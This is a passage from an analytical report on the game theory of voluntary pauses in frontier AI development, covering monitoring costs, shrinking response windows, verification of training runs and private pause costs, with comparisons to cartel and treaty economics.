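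A permanent race is a harsh response to an alarm that may be false. For c = 2, with the same alarm, a race of four periods is long enough to deter cheating, compared with two if detection were perfect. The developers then pause for an average of 20 periods between races, so they spend a sixth of their time racing even though neither ever cheats. This lowers the agreement's value to each developer from 80 to about 75. The loss to everyone else could be larger. A false alarm in a cartel gives customers lower prices, but a false alarm among AI developers starts the race that the pause was meant to prevent.

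An agreement that asked for less restraint would need less punishment to hold. Stigler expected a cartel with weak detection to keep its price close to the competitive one, so that nobody gained much by cheating. Green and Porter note that members do best by giving up some profit in normal times to make punishments rarer or shorter. Developers with poor inspections might likewise do better with a mild slowdown than with a full pause, if they could measure the slowdown.

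All the companies in Green and Porter's model also see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment has begun. If two developers acted on separate private suspicions, one might start racing in response to a suspected breach, and the other would see an unprovoked restart. A single inspector who reports to everyone at once would avoid this misunderstanding.

### How much monitoring would the parties pay for?

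A voluntary agreement can have inspectors only if its members are willing to pay them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers both this willingness and how much time a party has to respond to cheating. It models two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop capability research and continue safety research, but either could secretly resume capability research. Each country's payoff depends on what both do.

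| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not answer in time (T) | 3.2 |
| Both advance (R) | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 |

Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over the technology is worth 4 in total, which the countries split evenly unless one advances alone. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing reduces it by 0.8. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

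Monitoring turns up evidence of a secret advance at an average rate of m findings per month. The response window, w, is the time in which the other country can still answer before the cheat's gain is secure. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A country whose secret advance comes to light in time ends up in a race and gets R, and otherwise it gets T. Complying is at least as good as taking this gamble when

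m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)].

This is the deterrence floor. With Gan's payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so w = 12 and the floor is about 0.032 findings per month.

The participation ceiling comes from the cost. Each country pays η for every unit of m, and it will not pay more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. So m can be at most (C − R)/η. Gan sets η at 27, which gives a ceiling of 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling:

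ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

The cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating equals the agreement's value to the parties when w, the time they have to respond, is 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. If they have less time, the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

The floor in this example is a surprisingly low 32%. That chance of exposure is enough to deter a secret advance at the start, because a cheat loses so much if exposed. But if a country cheated anyway, perhaps because it had misjudged the odds, it would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, that chance would be 51%. A government could therefore rely on this agreement to make a breakout a bad bet, but not to stop one.

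### Why the window shrinks

Because chips accumulate during a pause, a follower that starts cheating in the second year needs less time to catch up with the halted leader than one that starts on the first day, even though the capability gap is the same. Gan again assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. As the time needed to catch up shrinks, deterring cheating requires more monitoring.

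| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of a joint pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. The window reaches the critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold. An observer who looked only at the two countries' models would see no change.

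That date is very sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If a country needs one month to restart after a finding, the date falls to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. The date also falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, which suggests that limits on installing new chips would help a pause last. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, the date moves out to month 25.5. This commitment makes the pause safer and therefore worth more, so each country has less to gain by breaking it and more reason to pay for monitoring.

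The threat to restart must also be believable. In the main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by waiting, so it races. But that example assumes milder catastrophe risks than the scenario on which Gan bases the model, where the risk is 80% with a race from the start and 2.3% with a 36-month joint pause. With these figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, and a follower that knew this could cheat without fearing a restart. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. Greater fear of a race makes both sides want a pause more, but it can also make the threat to restart less believable.

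### From countries to companies

None of these dates applies to AI developers or to real countries. Gan chose the values of survival and control without evidence and assumes every finding is true, which leaves out Green and Porter's problem of false alarms. False alarms would raise the floor and lower the ceiling, because they make the pause worth less. Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, as in the running example.

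The floor and the ceiling carry over to developers, who also need enough monitoring to deter each other and have a limit on what they will pay for it. The shrinking window also carries over, as long as developers keep adding chips while they pause. The shrinking window matches Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing fails when progress stays hidden for too long, but adds that the tolerable delay gets shorter as the pause goes on.

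Developers are probably in a harder position than Gan's countries because they are more alike. Gan's follower is slow to catch up partly because it has little compute and learns mostly from the leader, so its progress slows as it gets close. A follower that was still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so no agreement could start unless monitoring cost less, though halving the cost would be enough. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret progress would put the developer that cheated ahead at once, and an agreement could hold only if a small lead didn't settle the contest. In Gan's example, the agreement fails if a six-month lead is decisive and lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes a twelve-month lead.

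Short pauses are easier to maintain. Gan's countries plan to stop for 36 months, which is long enough for a cheat to overtake the others. A developer that cheats throughout a six-week pause gains about six weeks on its rivals, even if nobody finds out. That could still be worth a lot to a company whose lead is only a few months, but the window has hardly begun to shrink by the time everyone restarts.

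The countries in Gan's model also know each other's payoffs, which developers would not. If pausing costs one country 0.3 instead of 0.2, its gain from cooperating falls from 1.5 to 1.4 and the critical window rises from 6.89 to about 8.7 months, so the agreement ends around month 12. If pausing costs it 0.5, the critical window is about 13.6 months and the agreement can't hold even on the first day. A difference in cost that is small compared with the payoff from cooperating can therefore decide whether the agreement holds, and only the party that bears the cost can see it.

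### What inspections give away

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm of being watched. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this harm the main reason states have seldom agreed to limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive for all of them. A state has to be open enough for its rivals to see that it is complying, but that openness may threaten its security. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* notes that information collected to monitor an agreement can reveal other capabilities or targets. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival also exposes too much, no agreement is possible, even if both states sincerely want one. Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

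For a developer, the equivalent danger is losing trade secrets. An inspector who examines a data centre closely enough to rule out a secret training run may also learn how the company trains its models, what it is working on and how it serves its customers. A rival could use this information to catch up without breaking the agreement, or to make a later breach more profitable. The developer with the best unpublished method has the most to lose, and it can't explain why it objects to an inspection without revealing part of that method, so refusing may make it look guilty.

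Gan's figures suggest that if leaked information cost each party as much as the inspections, it would have the same effect on the ceiling as doubling η, and the agreement could never start.

Companies have a remedy that states mostly lack. They can hire an independent inspector, limit the report to whether each developer has kept its promise, and sue if the inspector reveals anything else. Outside evaluators who already work inside a company could do part of this job. But rivals have to trust the report without seeing its evidence. Stigler noted that some cartels inspected their members' accounts and still gained only limited assurance.

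### Checking a limit or building it into the chips

Hardware might reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. In *Part III* of a series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed device that would sit alongside an AI chip and produce trustworthy reports of how the chip had been used, without showing an inspector the work itself. They compare two kinds of agreement that could use it. In a verification-based agreement, the devices only report, and the parties respond to a breach by other means, most likely by abandoning the limits. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips refuse to run forbidden computations, and all or most of the parties must approve any change to the rules.

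Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask which would be more stable. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth U, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A side that defects first wins the race with probability P, provided there is no catastrophe. Cooperation is stable when

U × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × P < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%, barely above the 50% chance in an even race. By the same inequality, if winning is worth 1.5, a risk above one third would keep both sides in the agreement even if the first to defect were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look worse than it would to most governments or companies.

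The comparison then depends on how large a lead a cheat could build. Under verification alone, the others still control their own chips and can restart as soon as they learn of a breach, so the first defector's chance of winning stays fairly close to one half. Enforced limits prevent ordinary breaches, but if they failed on one side only, the other side would still be bound by the limits on its own chips and would lose time getting free of them. In Gan's terms, this is a delay in responding, and in the main example each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification-based agreements to be more stable in most cases.

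They make an exception for a contest that a cheater could win before anyone could react. Verification would not deter cheating in that case, and only limits that prevented the breach would help. With nearly continuous monitoring, the cheater might have to win within hours, which they considered implausible in 2025. Enforced limits would also avoid the sudden collapse of the agreement that can follow a breach under verification alone, when everyone has large amounts of unrestricted compute ready.

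Rules enforced by hardware are also harder to write, because a chip would have to identify a dangerous computation from technical information alone, and harm often depends on what people do with the result. In a voluntary agreement among companies, a developer that can't be sure what a pause will cost may accept a promise it can abandon, but hesitate to buy machines that will enforce the promise even after its circumstances change.

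### What can be checked in 2026

Large training runs are the easiest to check because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, presented in 2026) proposes finding existing chips through supply records, power consumption, mandatory reports, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections, and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would then determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Governments would use their intelligence agencies and police for much of this work. A group of companies would have neither, so it would depend on members opening their data centres to inspectors and on suppliers and staff being willing to talk.

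Inspectors still need continuing physical access to chips to check how they are used. Scher and colleagues describe remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant party what it is running, as still at an early stage. Their plan therefore faces Coe and Vaynman's problem, and they list leaks of sensitive information among its risks. They also acknowledge that the time to a breakout could be short if existing chips stay in place. Scrapping the chips might extend it to a decade or more, but no developer would agree to that while using them to serve its customers.

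Research is much harder to check than training because it can advance without a large run. To detect it, Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and the fact that few people have the right skills, perhaps tens of thousands at most. They include research in their proposed halt because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a run would need about a ninth as much. Developers that stopped large training runs but continued their research, as Anthropic did during its six-week delay, would make a later restart faster and harder to detect.

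## Who joins when pause costs are private

Even perfect inspections can't show whether a rival will want to stay paused, because that depends on the rival's pause cost, which is private. To isolate the effect of not knowing that cost, we again assume that each developer immediately notices if the other restarts.

### Fear of pausing alone

When the developers in the running example know each other's costs, a pause can last if neither cost is above 8δ − 2. With private costs, each developer has to decide whether to pause in the first period without knowing whether its rival will. Suppose that each pauses if its own cost is no higher than some cutoff c, and that both race forever once either has raced. Costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8, so the chance that the rival pauses is p = c/8.

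At the cutoff, a developer is indifferent between pausing and racing.

- If the rival pauses, the totals are the same as with public costs, so pausing is better by (8δ − 2 − c)/(1 − δ).
- If the rival races, pausing yields 2 − c in the first period and racing yields 4. Both race afterwards in either case, so pausing is worse by 2 + c.

The first case has probability p and the second 1 − p. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss and multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

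p(8δ − 2 − c) = (1 − p)(1 − δ)(2 + c).

With p = c/8, this becomes δc² − (14δ − 8)c + 16(1 − δ) = 0. At δ = 0.9 the larger solution is about 4.74, compared with a cutoff of 5.2 when costs are public. At δ = 0.75 there is no solution, so nobody pauses.

| δ | Cutoff with public costs | Cutoff with private costs | Pairs that pause, public costs | Pairs that pause, private costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
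| 0.75 | 4.00 | None | 25% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 4.40 | 2.00 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.85 | 4.80 | 3.86 | 36% | 23% |
| 0.90 | 5.20 | 4.74 | 42% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 5.60 | 5.42 | 49% | 46% |
| 0.99 | 5.92 | 5.89 | 55% | 54% |

A developer with a cost of 5 at δ = 0.9 would keep a pause with a rival it knew was willing. It races because there is a 41% chance that the rival is unwilling, and its small gain from a joint pause doesn't justify the risk of pausing alone.

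At δ = 0.75, this fear eventually leads every developer to race. Suppose everyone first expects all developers with costs up to 4 to pause, as they would if costs were public. The chance that a rival will pause is then one half, which is too low for developers with costs above 2.8, so they drop out. Once everyone expects that, the chance falls to 35%, and developers with costs above 2.1 drop out too. The next cutoffs are about 1.5, 0.9 and 0.03, and after that even a developer that loses nothing by pausing prefers to race. A quarter of all pairs would have kept the pause if each developer had known the other's cost.

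The agreement also breaks down suddenly. As δ falls towards 0.8, the cutoff shrinks to 2, and it disappears just below 0.8. A slightly slower response to cheating could therefore end an agreement that had seemed only a little fragile.

Private costs do much less harm when rivals respond quickly, because a developer that finds itself pausing alone can soon start racing too. At δ = 0.99, or periods of about a month, the two cutoffs are almost equal. But this assumes that a developer pausing alone for a month loses only a month's worth of ground. The public-cost condition doesn't include the payoff from pausing alone, since willing developers that know each other's costs never expect to pause alone. With private costs, that payoff can determine whether a cutoff exists. In the example, a lone pauser gets 2 less than it would by racing, in addition to its own pause cost. If the difference were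 more than about 10, perhaps because the customers it lost never came back, no cutoff would exist even at δ = 0.9.

Developers' willingness to pause also depends on what they expect of each other. At δ = 0.9 the equation has a second, smaller solution of about 0.38, where the chance of a willing rival is about 5%. If developers think the chance is lower than that, fewer and fewer of them are willing until none are, as at δ = 0.75. If they think it is higher, more and more become willing until the cutoff reaches 4.74. So a pause needs some initial trust, but only a little at this δ.

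In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) proposes a consortium of AI developers and derives a condition for lasting cooperation by comparing payoffs that all the players know. Because this condition treats costs as public, it would overstate how often the consortium held together if members were unsure of each other's costs. Young also only sketches the proof and relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, although the audits in the model miss a fifth of the violations they look for.

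### What cartels can do with private costs

Companies in a cartel face a similar difficulty, because each knows its own production cost better than the others do. Cramton and Palfrey (1990), in *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs*, ask which agreements such companies can sustain. Members must have no reason to misstate their costs, and each must earn enough from the cartel not to prefer competition. When companies have different, privately known costs, a large cartel cannot meet both requirements and still earn the full monopoly profit.

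The result reverses if the companies are uncertain about a single cost that they share. A large cartel can then collude perfectly, probably because no member's report matters much when many others have evidence about the same cost. A pause has both shared and private costs. Future chip prices and demand for a delayed generation of models affect every developer, but only one company may know that it has found a better training method. By this reasoning, adding members to a pause makes uncertainty about private costs harder to deal with, but not uncertainty about shared ones.

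Cramton and Palfrey also find that large cartels can overcome the problem if an agreement doesn't need every member's approval. The running example suggests why. Three quarters of developers have costs below 6, so they would prefer a perfectly enforced joint pause to a race. With three developers, the chance that all of them prefer the pause is 42%, and the chance that a majority does is 84%. With nine, the chance that all do falls to 8%, while the chance that a majority does rises to 95%. But a majority vote only helps if the outvoted members comply, and in a voluntary pause they can leave and carry on training.

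### What refusing to join gives away

So far this report has treated a developer that stays out as just another racer. But rivals can also learn something about a company from its refusal, and may change their plans because of it. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990), a working paper published in a journal in 1995, studies this effect. In its model, everyone votes on a proposed agreement after learning their own private information. If anyone votes no, they all compete, and the others may draw conclusions from the vote.

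The main example has two companies, each with a cost per unit of output that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The market price is 1 minus their total output. Under the proposed cartel, the company with the lower cost produces the monopoly output, the other produces nothing, and they divide the revenue so that reporting costs honestly is worthwhile. If either company refuses to join, each chooses its own output.

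If a rival learns nothing from a company's refusal to join, every company does better in the cartel. By Cramton and Palfrey's formulas, a company with no production cost expects a profit of 0.188 in the cartel and 0.172 from competition. But a rival surprised by a refusal would probably infer that the company has low costs, since low-cost companies gain least from the cartel. The rival then expects a strong competitor and cuts its own output. This raises the zero-cost company's profit from competing to 0.198, so it does better by refusing.

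To rule out arbitrary suspicions, Cramton and Palfrey require the rival to blame a refusal on exactly those companies that would gain by refusing if the rival blamed them. In the example, these are the companies with costs below 0.444. The cartel therefore can't count on unanimous approval, even though every company would approve it if refusing revealed nothing about the company's costs.

That conclusion depends on how carefully rivals interpret a refusal. Cramton and Palfrey check a weaker restriction, the intuitive criterion, under which the rival rules out only companies that could not gain by refusing, whatever the rival believed. The cartel survives under it because the rival may assume that the refuser has a cost of 0.562, the highest cost at which refusing could be worthwhile, and the rival has no reason to concede anything to such a weak competitor.

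In other cases, an agreement holds because companies fear that refusing it would reveal their costs. Suppose the companies consider a rule that any company that produces must produce at least a small minimum. A high-cost company would prefer ordinary competition, where it could sell a little at a small profit. But if it refused the rule, its rival would infer that its costs were high and expand production, which would wipe out that profit. So no company gains by refusing.

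Refusing to pause can help or hurt an AI developer, depending on how its rivals react to what they infer from the refusal. In the running example, the inference makes no difference, because once the pause fails a rival races whatever it believes. In practice, a refusal might lead rivals to suspect that the developer's next model is unusually promising. If they conceded part of the market, the developer would benefit from refusing, as the low-cost company does. If they instead trained faster and spent less on safety, refusing would do the developer more harm, and joining would look better. The second response seems more likely when every developer believes it can still win. Either way, developers that sign a voluntary pause must still want to keep it, unlike Cramton and Palfrey's companies, which are bound by their agreement once all have approved it.

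### A limit on any bargain

Willing developers might try to win over a reluctant one with money. Private information limits what they can achieve, however cleverly they bargain. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove this for one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows only what the object is worth to itself. Ideally, they would trade whenever it is worth more to the buyer. No procedure can ensure this under the following conditions:

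- The two values are independent and can fall anywhere in ranges that overlap.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.
- Either can walk away after learning its own value.
- Nobody outside the deal contributes money.

A seller gains by overstating how much it values the object, and a buyer by understating it. A procedure can make honesty worthwhile only by leaving each of them a share of the gains, and the shares they need add up to more than the trade produces. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best procedure has them trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least ¼. They then trade in 28% of cases instead of 50%, but still obtain 84% of the possible gains because the trades that fail are the least valuable ones.

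A joint pause has the same structure when one developer wants it and the other would need compensation. In the running example, the two developers together gain from a joint pause if their costs add up to less than 12, which is true of seven eighths of pairs. Without payments, both developers want the pause in only nine sixteenths of pairs. Myerson and Satterthwaite's method, applied to a perfectly enforced pause, shows that payments between the developers cannot close this gap completely. An outsider would have to add about 2.2 in each period to get every pair that would gain to report their costs honestly and agree.

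How much this matters for real developers depends on whether they meet the theorem's conditions. They can certainly walk away, and no outsider has offered to pay them to pause. It is less clear that their costs are independent, since shared chip prices and customer demand make those costs move together. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* cites work showing that the result can change when the parties' private information is related, and can fail when quantities are continuous. A full pause is all or nothing, like the sale of a single object, but developers can choose any degree of pacing. Pacing might therefore be easier to bargain over than a pause, though it is harder to check.

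Risk-neutrality is also a strong assumption for companies that owe billions for compute whether or not their models sell. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that efficient trade is possible if the parties are risk-averse enough. The theorem also depends on which values are possible. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's own counterexample, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The theorem therefore leaves open whether developers can reach an efficient pause, but it explains why a reluctant developer's account of its costs deserves suspicion when a payment depends on that account.

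The obstacle grows with the number of parties. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) considers a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, which is closer to a joint pause than a sale is. If each party's gain or loss is private and independent of the others', the chance that they agree on yes when yes is efficient goes to zero as the number of parties grows. The paper gives an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

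Large groups can also fail to agree when their members' information is related. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, allow preferences and information to depend heavily on each other, and still find that voluntary bargaining fails completely in large groups if the procedure is anonymous. These results apply as the number of participants grows without limit. A handful of frontier developers that know each other by name are in a much better position, but each extra company whose consent they need still makes agreement harder.

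### Waiting until enough others have signed

If developers stay out because they fear pausing alone, an obvious remedy is a minimum-participation clause, under which an agreement takes effect only when a stated number of parties have joined. Economists who study environmental treaties often discuss such clauses. *Modesty pays* (Finus 2004) explains that the standard model predicts only small groups of members. It lists these clauses among the changes economists have made to that model to account for widely supported treaties such as the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

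Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examine minimum ratification requirements in *Creating a good atmosphere*, where each country has private information about how much it would gain from action on climate change. They find that the best number of ratifications to require is fairly robust to changes in circumstances, which is useful when drafters can't observe the parties' gains. They also find that having many countries may improve the prospects for a treaty. This is compatible with Mailath and Postlewaite's result, which requires unanimity, because a treaty that needs only part of a large group can survive some refusals.

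In this version of the running example, a clause starts the pause only if both developers sign. We first assume that signatories can't cheat, perhaps because their chips won't run a large training job. If the rival signs, signing gives a developer 10 − c instead of 4. If the rival doesn't sign, they race and signing makes no difference. So every developer with a cost below 6 signs, whatever it believes about its rival, and the pause starts in 56% of pairs, even at δ = 0.75. Without the clause, a signatory would have to pause whether or not its rival had signed, and nobody would sign.

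The clause is much less useful if signatories can cheat, because a rival that would otherwise stay out can sign and then break its promise. A developer with a cost of 7 doesn't want a joint pause but does want its rival to pause. If it refuses to sign, the rival keeps racing and the developer gets 4. If it signs and then trains anyway, it gets 12 until the rival responds. So every developer signs, and nobody can infer a developer's cost from its signature. A developer deciding whether to keep its promise is then as likely to face a willing rival as it was without the clause. The cutoff is again 4.74 at δ = 0.9, and at δ = 0.75 nobody pauses.

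A deposit could make the clause work. Suppose each signatory hands over 8, the most a developer could gain by signing and cheating (12 − 4), and loses it if it breaks the pause. Developers with costs above 6 then have no reason to sign, and those with costs below 6 do best by signing and keeping the pause at any value of δ. The deposit doesn't depend on anyone's pause cost, so nobody has to find out what those costs are, but it does depend on the prize. If racing alone for one period yielded 100 instead of 12, the deposit would have to be 96. Someone all the developers trust would also have to hold the money and decide whether a breach had occurred, and an innocent developer could lose its deposit to a false alarm.

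With more than two developers, the clause must also specify how many have to join for the pause to take effect. Requiring all of them gives every company a veto. Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down if every rival did, which worked roughly this way. If five developers had costs like those in the running example, there would be a 76% chance that at least one preferred racing even to a perfectly enforced pause. Tech Trenches' prediction that some rival will always refuse is therefore too strong, but a refusal would be likely even if everyone acted in good faith.

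A lower threshold lets a pause start without every developer, but it also gives willing developers a reason to stay out. Suppose there are three developers whose signatures are binding. A developer that races while the other two pause gets 14, and two that pause while the third races get 6 each, minus their own pause costs. If all three have to sign, every developer with a cost below 6 does so, and the pause starts in 42% of cases. If two are enough, a developer that expects both rivals to sign does better by staying out and getting 14, so its only reason to sign is that its signature might be the one that starts the pause. Only developers with costs below about 1.4 then sign, and the pause starts in 8% of cases.

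These percentages depend on the payoffs, and a lower threshold could do better if outsiders gained little from the others' restraint. But the example shows why a rule that tolerates refusals can attract fewer members than one that doesn't. The majority vote discussed earlier had the opposite effect because it bound the losing side.

A developer with a cost above 6 will not want an equal pause, whatever the threshold. If its rivals need it to join, they have to ask less of it or pay it, which gives it good reason to exaggerate its cost.

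## Dividing the restraint when costs are private

Developers that join an agreement must still decide how much each will hold back. Their total loss is smallest if those with the lowest costs hold back most, but each developer has to rely on the others to report their own costs truthfully.

### Why everyone claims a high cost

In this report's example, two developers each plan a training run in every period, but their agreement allows only one run per period. Holding back a run costs a developer either 1 or 5, with equal probability. Each developer's cost is independent of the other's and of costs in earlier periods, and only that developer knows it. We assume for now that a developer told to hold back does so.

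If the developers toss a coin to decide whose run to stop, they lose 3 on average, because stopping the chosen run is as likely to cost 5 as 1. If they always stop the run that costs less to stop, they lose 5 only when both costs are 5, which happens a quarter of the time, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2. Giving each developer the same chance of having to stop wastes more in a larger group. If five developers had to stop one run, a random draw would still cost 3 on average, but choosing the run with the lowest cost would reduce the average to about 1.1.

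To find which run costs less to stop, the developers could each state their cost, stop the run with the lower stated cost, and toss a coin if the two are equal. If its rival states its cost honestly, a developer can expect the following.

| True cost | Claimed cost | Chance of holding back | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 3/4 | 3.75 |

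A low-cost developer gains 0.5 by lying, whether or not its rival lies. So both always claim a cost of 5, they toss a coin every time, and the average loss returns to 3.

A cleverer way of using the claims would not help, because both types want to hold back as rarely as possible. If one claim let developers hold back less often, every developer would make that claim.

### Charging for the claim

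If the developers charge between 0.5 and 2.5 for claiming a cost of 5, neither type gains by lying. A charge of at least 0.5 cancels the low-cost developer's gain from claiming 5. A charge above 2.5 would give a high-cost developer a reason to claim a low cost, because that lie would raise its expected cost by only 2.5, from 1.25 to 3.75.

If each developer pays the charge to its rival, the payments cancel out and the average total loss is 2. With a charge of 1, a low-cost developer expects to lose 0.25 per period and a high-cost developer 1.75. With a coin toss, they would expect to lose 0.5 and 2.5, so both types prefer the charge. The obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found does not arise here, partly because the two developers start from equal positions, whereas in a sale one party owns the object.

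If nobody receives the money, the charge is a further loss. A charge of 0.5 brings the total to 2.5, which is still better than a coin toss, but a charge above 1 would make it worse. This modest benefit depends on there being only two possible costs, far apart. If costs were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8, a coin toss would cost 4 on average. Stopping the run with the lower cost would cost about 2.7, but the charges needed to keep the developers honest would add another 2.7, bringing the total to about 5.3. The developers would then do better to toss a coin.

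Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico (2004), in *Collusion and Price Rigidity*, find the same trade-off in cartels. Cartel members lie in the opposite direction, because the lowest-cost company should make the sales, so a high-cost company gains by posing as a low-cost one. In the model, each company draws a new private cost in every period, and any punishment, such as a price war, hurts all members equally. Under these assumptions, a cartel that fully sorts its members by cost can do no better than ordinary competition. If the companies are patient and their costs follow a log-concave distribution, they do best to charge one fixed price whatever their costs. Many common distributions are log-concave, including the uniform and the normal, but one with separate clusters of low and high costs may not be.

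### Bidding rings with and without side payments

A bidding ring is a cartel of buyers who agree not to compete in an auction. *Bidding Rings* (McAfee and McMillan, working paper 1990, journal version 1992) compares two kinds. Members of a weak ring cannot pay one another, and the best they can do is submit identical bids. This keeps the price down, but which member wins is left to chance, even if one values the object far more than the rest. Members of a strong ring can pay one another and keep newcomers out. They in effect hold their own auction for the object, so the member that values it most can get it and compensate the others.

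The coin toss in the two-run example corresponds to the weak ring's identical bids, and the charge paid to the rival to the strong ring's second auction. Developers are probably closer to a weak ring, because they can't keep newcomers out and a payment to a rival for not training would be hard to defend to shareholders or competition authorities.

Courts might not enforce payments that developers agreed on. Zhang (2022) studies a bidding cartel that can neither verify what its members report nor compel them to pay, so it has to make both honesty and payment worthwhile. In the two-run example, a developer that refused to pay a charge of 0.5 would save 0.5 once. If both developers then went back to tossing coins forever, it would lose 0.5 on average in every later period. The developer therefore pays as long as δ is at least ½.

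### Paying with future favours

Companies that can't exchange money can exchange market share instead. In *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, Athey and Bagwell (2001) assume that companies compete on price indefinitely and see one another's prices. In every period, each company privately learns its new cost, which is unrelated to its earlier costs or to any other company's. In the most profitable schemes, a company with a high cost gives up sales now and can expect a larger share of the market later. If costs can take only a few values and the companies are patient enough, the cartel earns as much as it would if all costs were public.

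The companies can do this without waste because they wait to settle their debts until their costs are equal, when total cost is the same whichever company makes the sale.

Favours can replace the charge in the two-run example in the same way. Suppose when the claims differ, the developer that claimed 5 goes ahead with its run but owes a favour in the next period. If the next claims match, that developer holds back, with no coin toss. If they differ, the developer with the lower claim holds back as usual, and a new favour replaces the old one. After matching claims, nobody owes anything.

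When the next claims match, which happens half the time, a developer that owes a favour is certain to hold back, rather than having a one-half chance of doing so. Holding back costs it 3 on average in those cases, so owing the favour costs it ½ × ½ × 3 = 0.75. If the rival also claims 5, the developer owes nothing, but by claiming 5 it has given up a favour worth 0.75 to it. At δ = 0.9, a loss of 0.75 in the next period is equivalent to a loss of 0.675 now. This is between 0.5 and 2.5, so both types tell the truth. The developers always stop the run that costs less to stop, and the average loss is 2 without any payment.

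The arrangement works if δ is at least ⅔. It also works with a longer delay before the favour is due, up to a limit. At δ = 0.9, the developers could wait three periods to return the favour but not four, because by then it would be worth less than the 0.5 that a low-cost developer gains by lying.

Honest developers with high costs must also repay favours, because nobody can tell their claims from false ones. Green and Porter's cartels punish innocent members for a similar reason. Having to repay favours deters only false claims, so the threat of a race still has to deter open breaches, including those by a developer that owes a favour when its cost is 5.

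### When cost differences last

Favours work badly if a developer with a high cost this period will also have one in the next. If the costs in the two-run example never changed, a low-cost and a high-cost developer would never have equal costs, so every repaid favour would stop a run that costs 5 to stop and let one that costs 1 to stop go ahead. Patience wouldn't solve this, because both types want to hold back as little as possible over the life of the agreement. Without payments or other penalties, they will be honest only if claiming a high cost leads to the same total restraint as claiming a low one. The average loss per period is 3 again.

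*Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008) proves a similar result for cartels. Each company's costs are again private and independent of its rivals' costs, but they may carry over from one period to the next. If costs never change, the best arrangement is for all companies to charge the same price and split the market equally, regardless of cost, provided that the companies are patient enough and the distribution of costs is log-concave.

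Under the conditions of the theorem, a cartel is worse off if it establishes at the start which company has the lowest cost and lets that company make most of the sales from then on. A company that appeared to have low costs would gain a larger share forever, so even a high-cost company would sacrifice a great deal to appear that way. To deter high-cost companies, the cartel would have to make the proof expensive, for example through a long period of low prices, and this would cost more than the cartel later saved.

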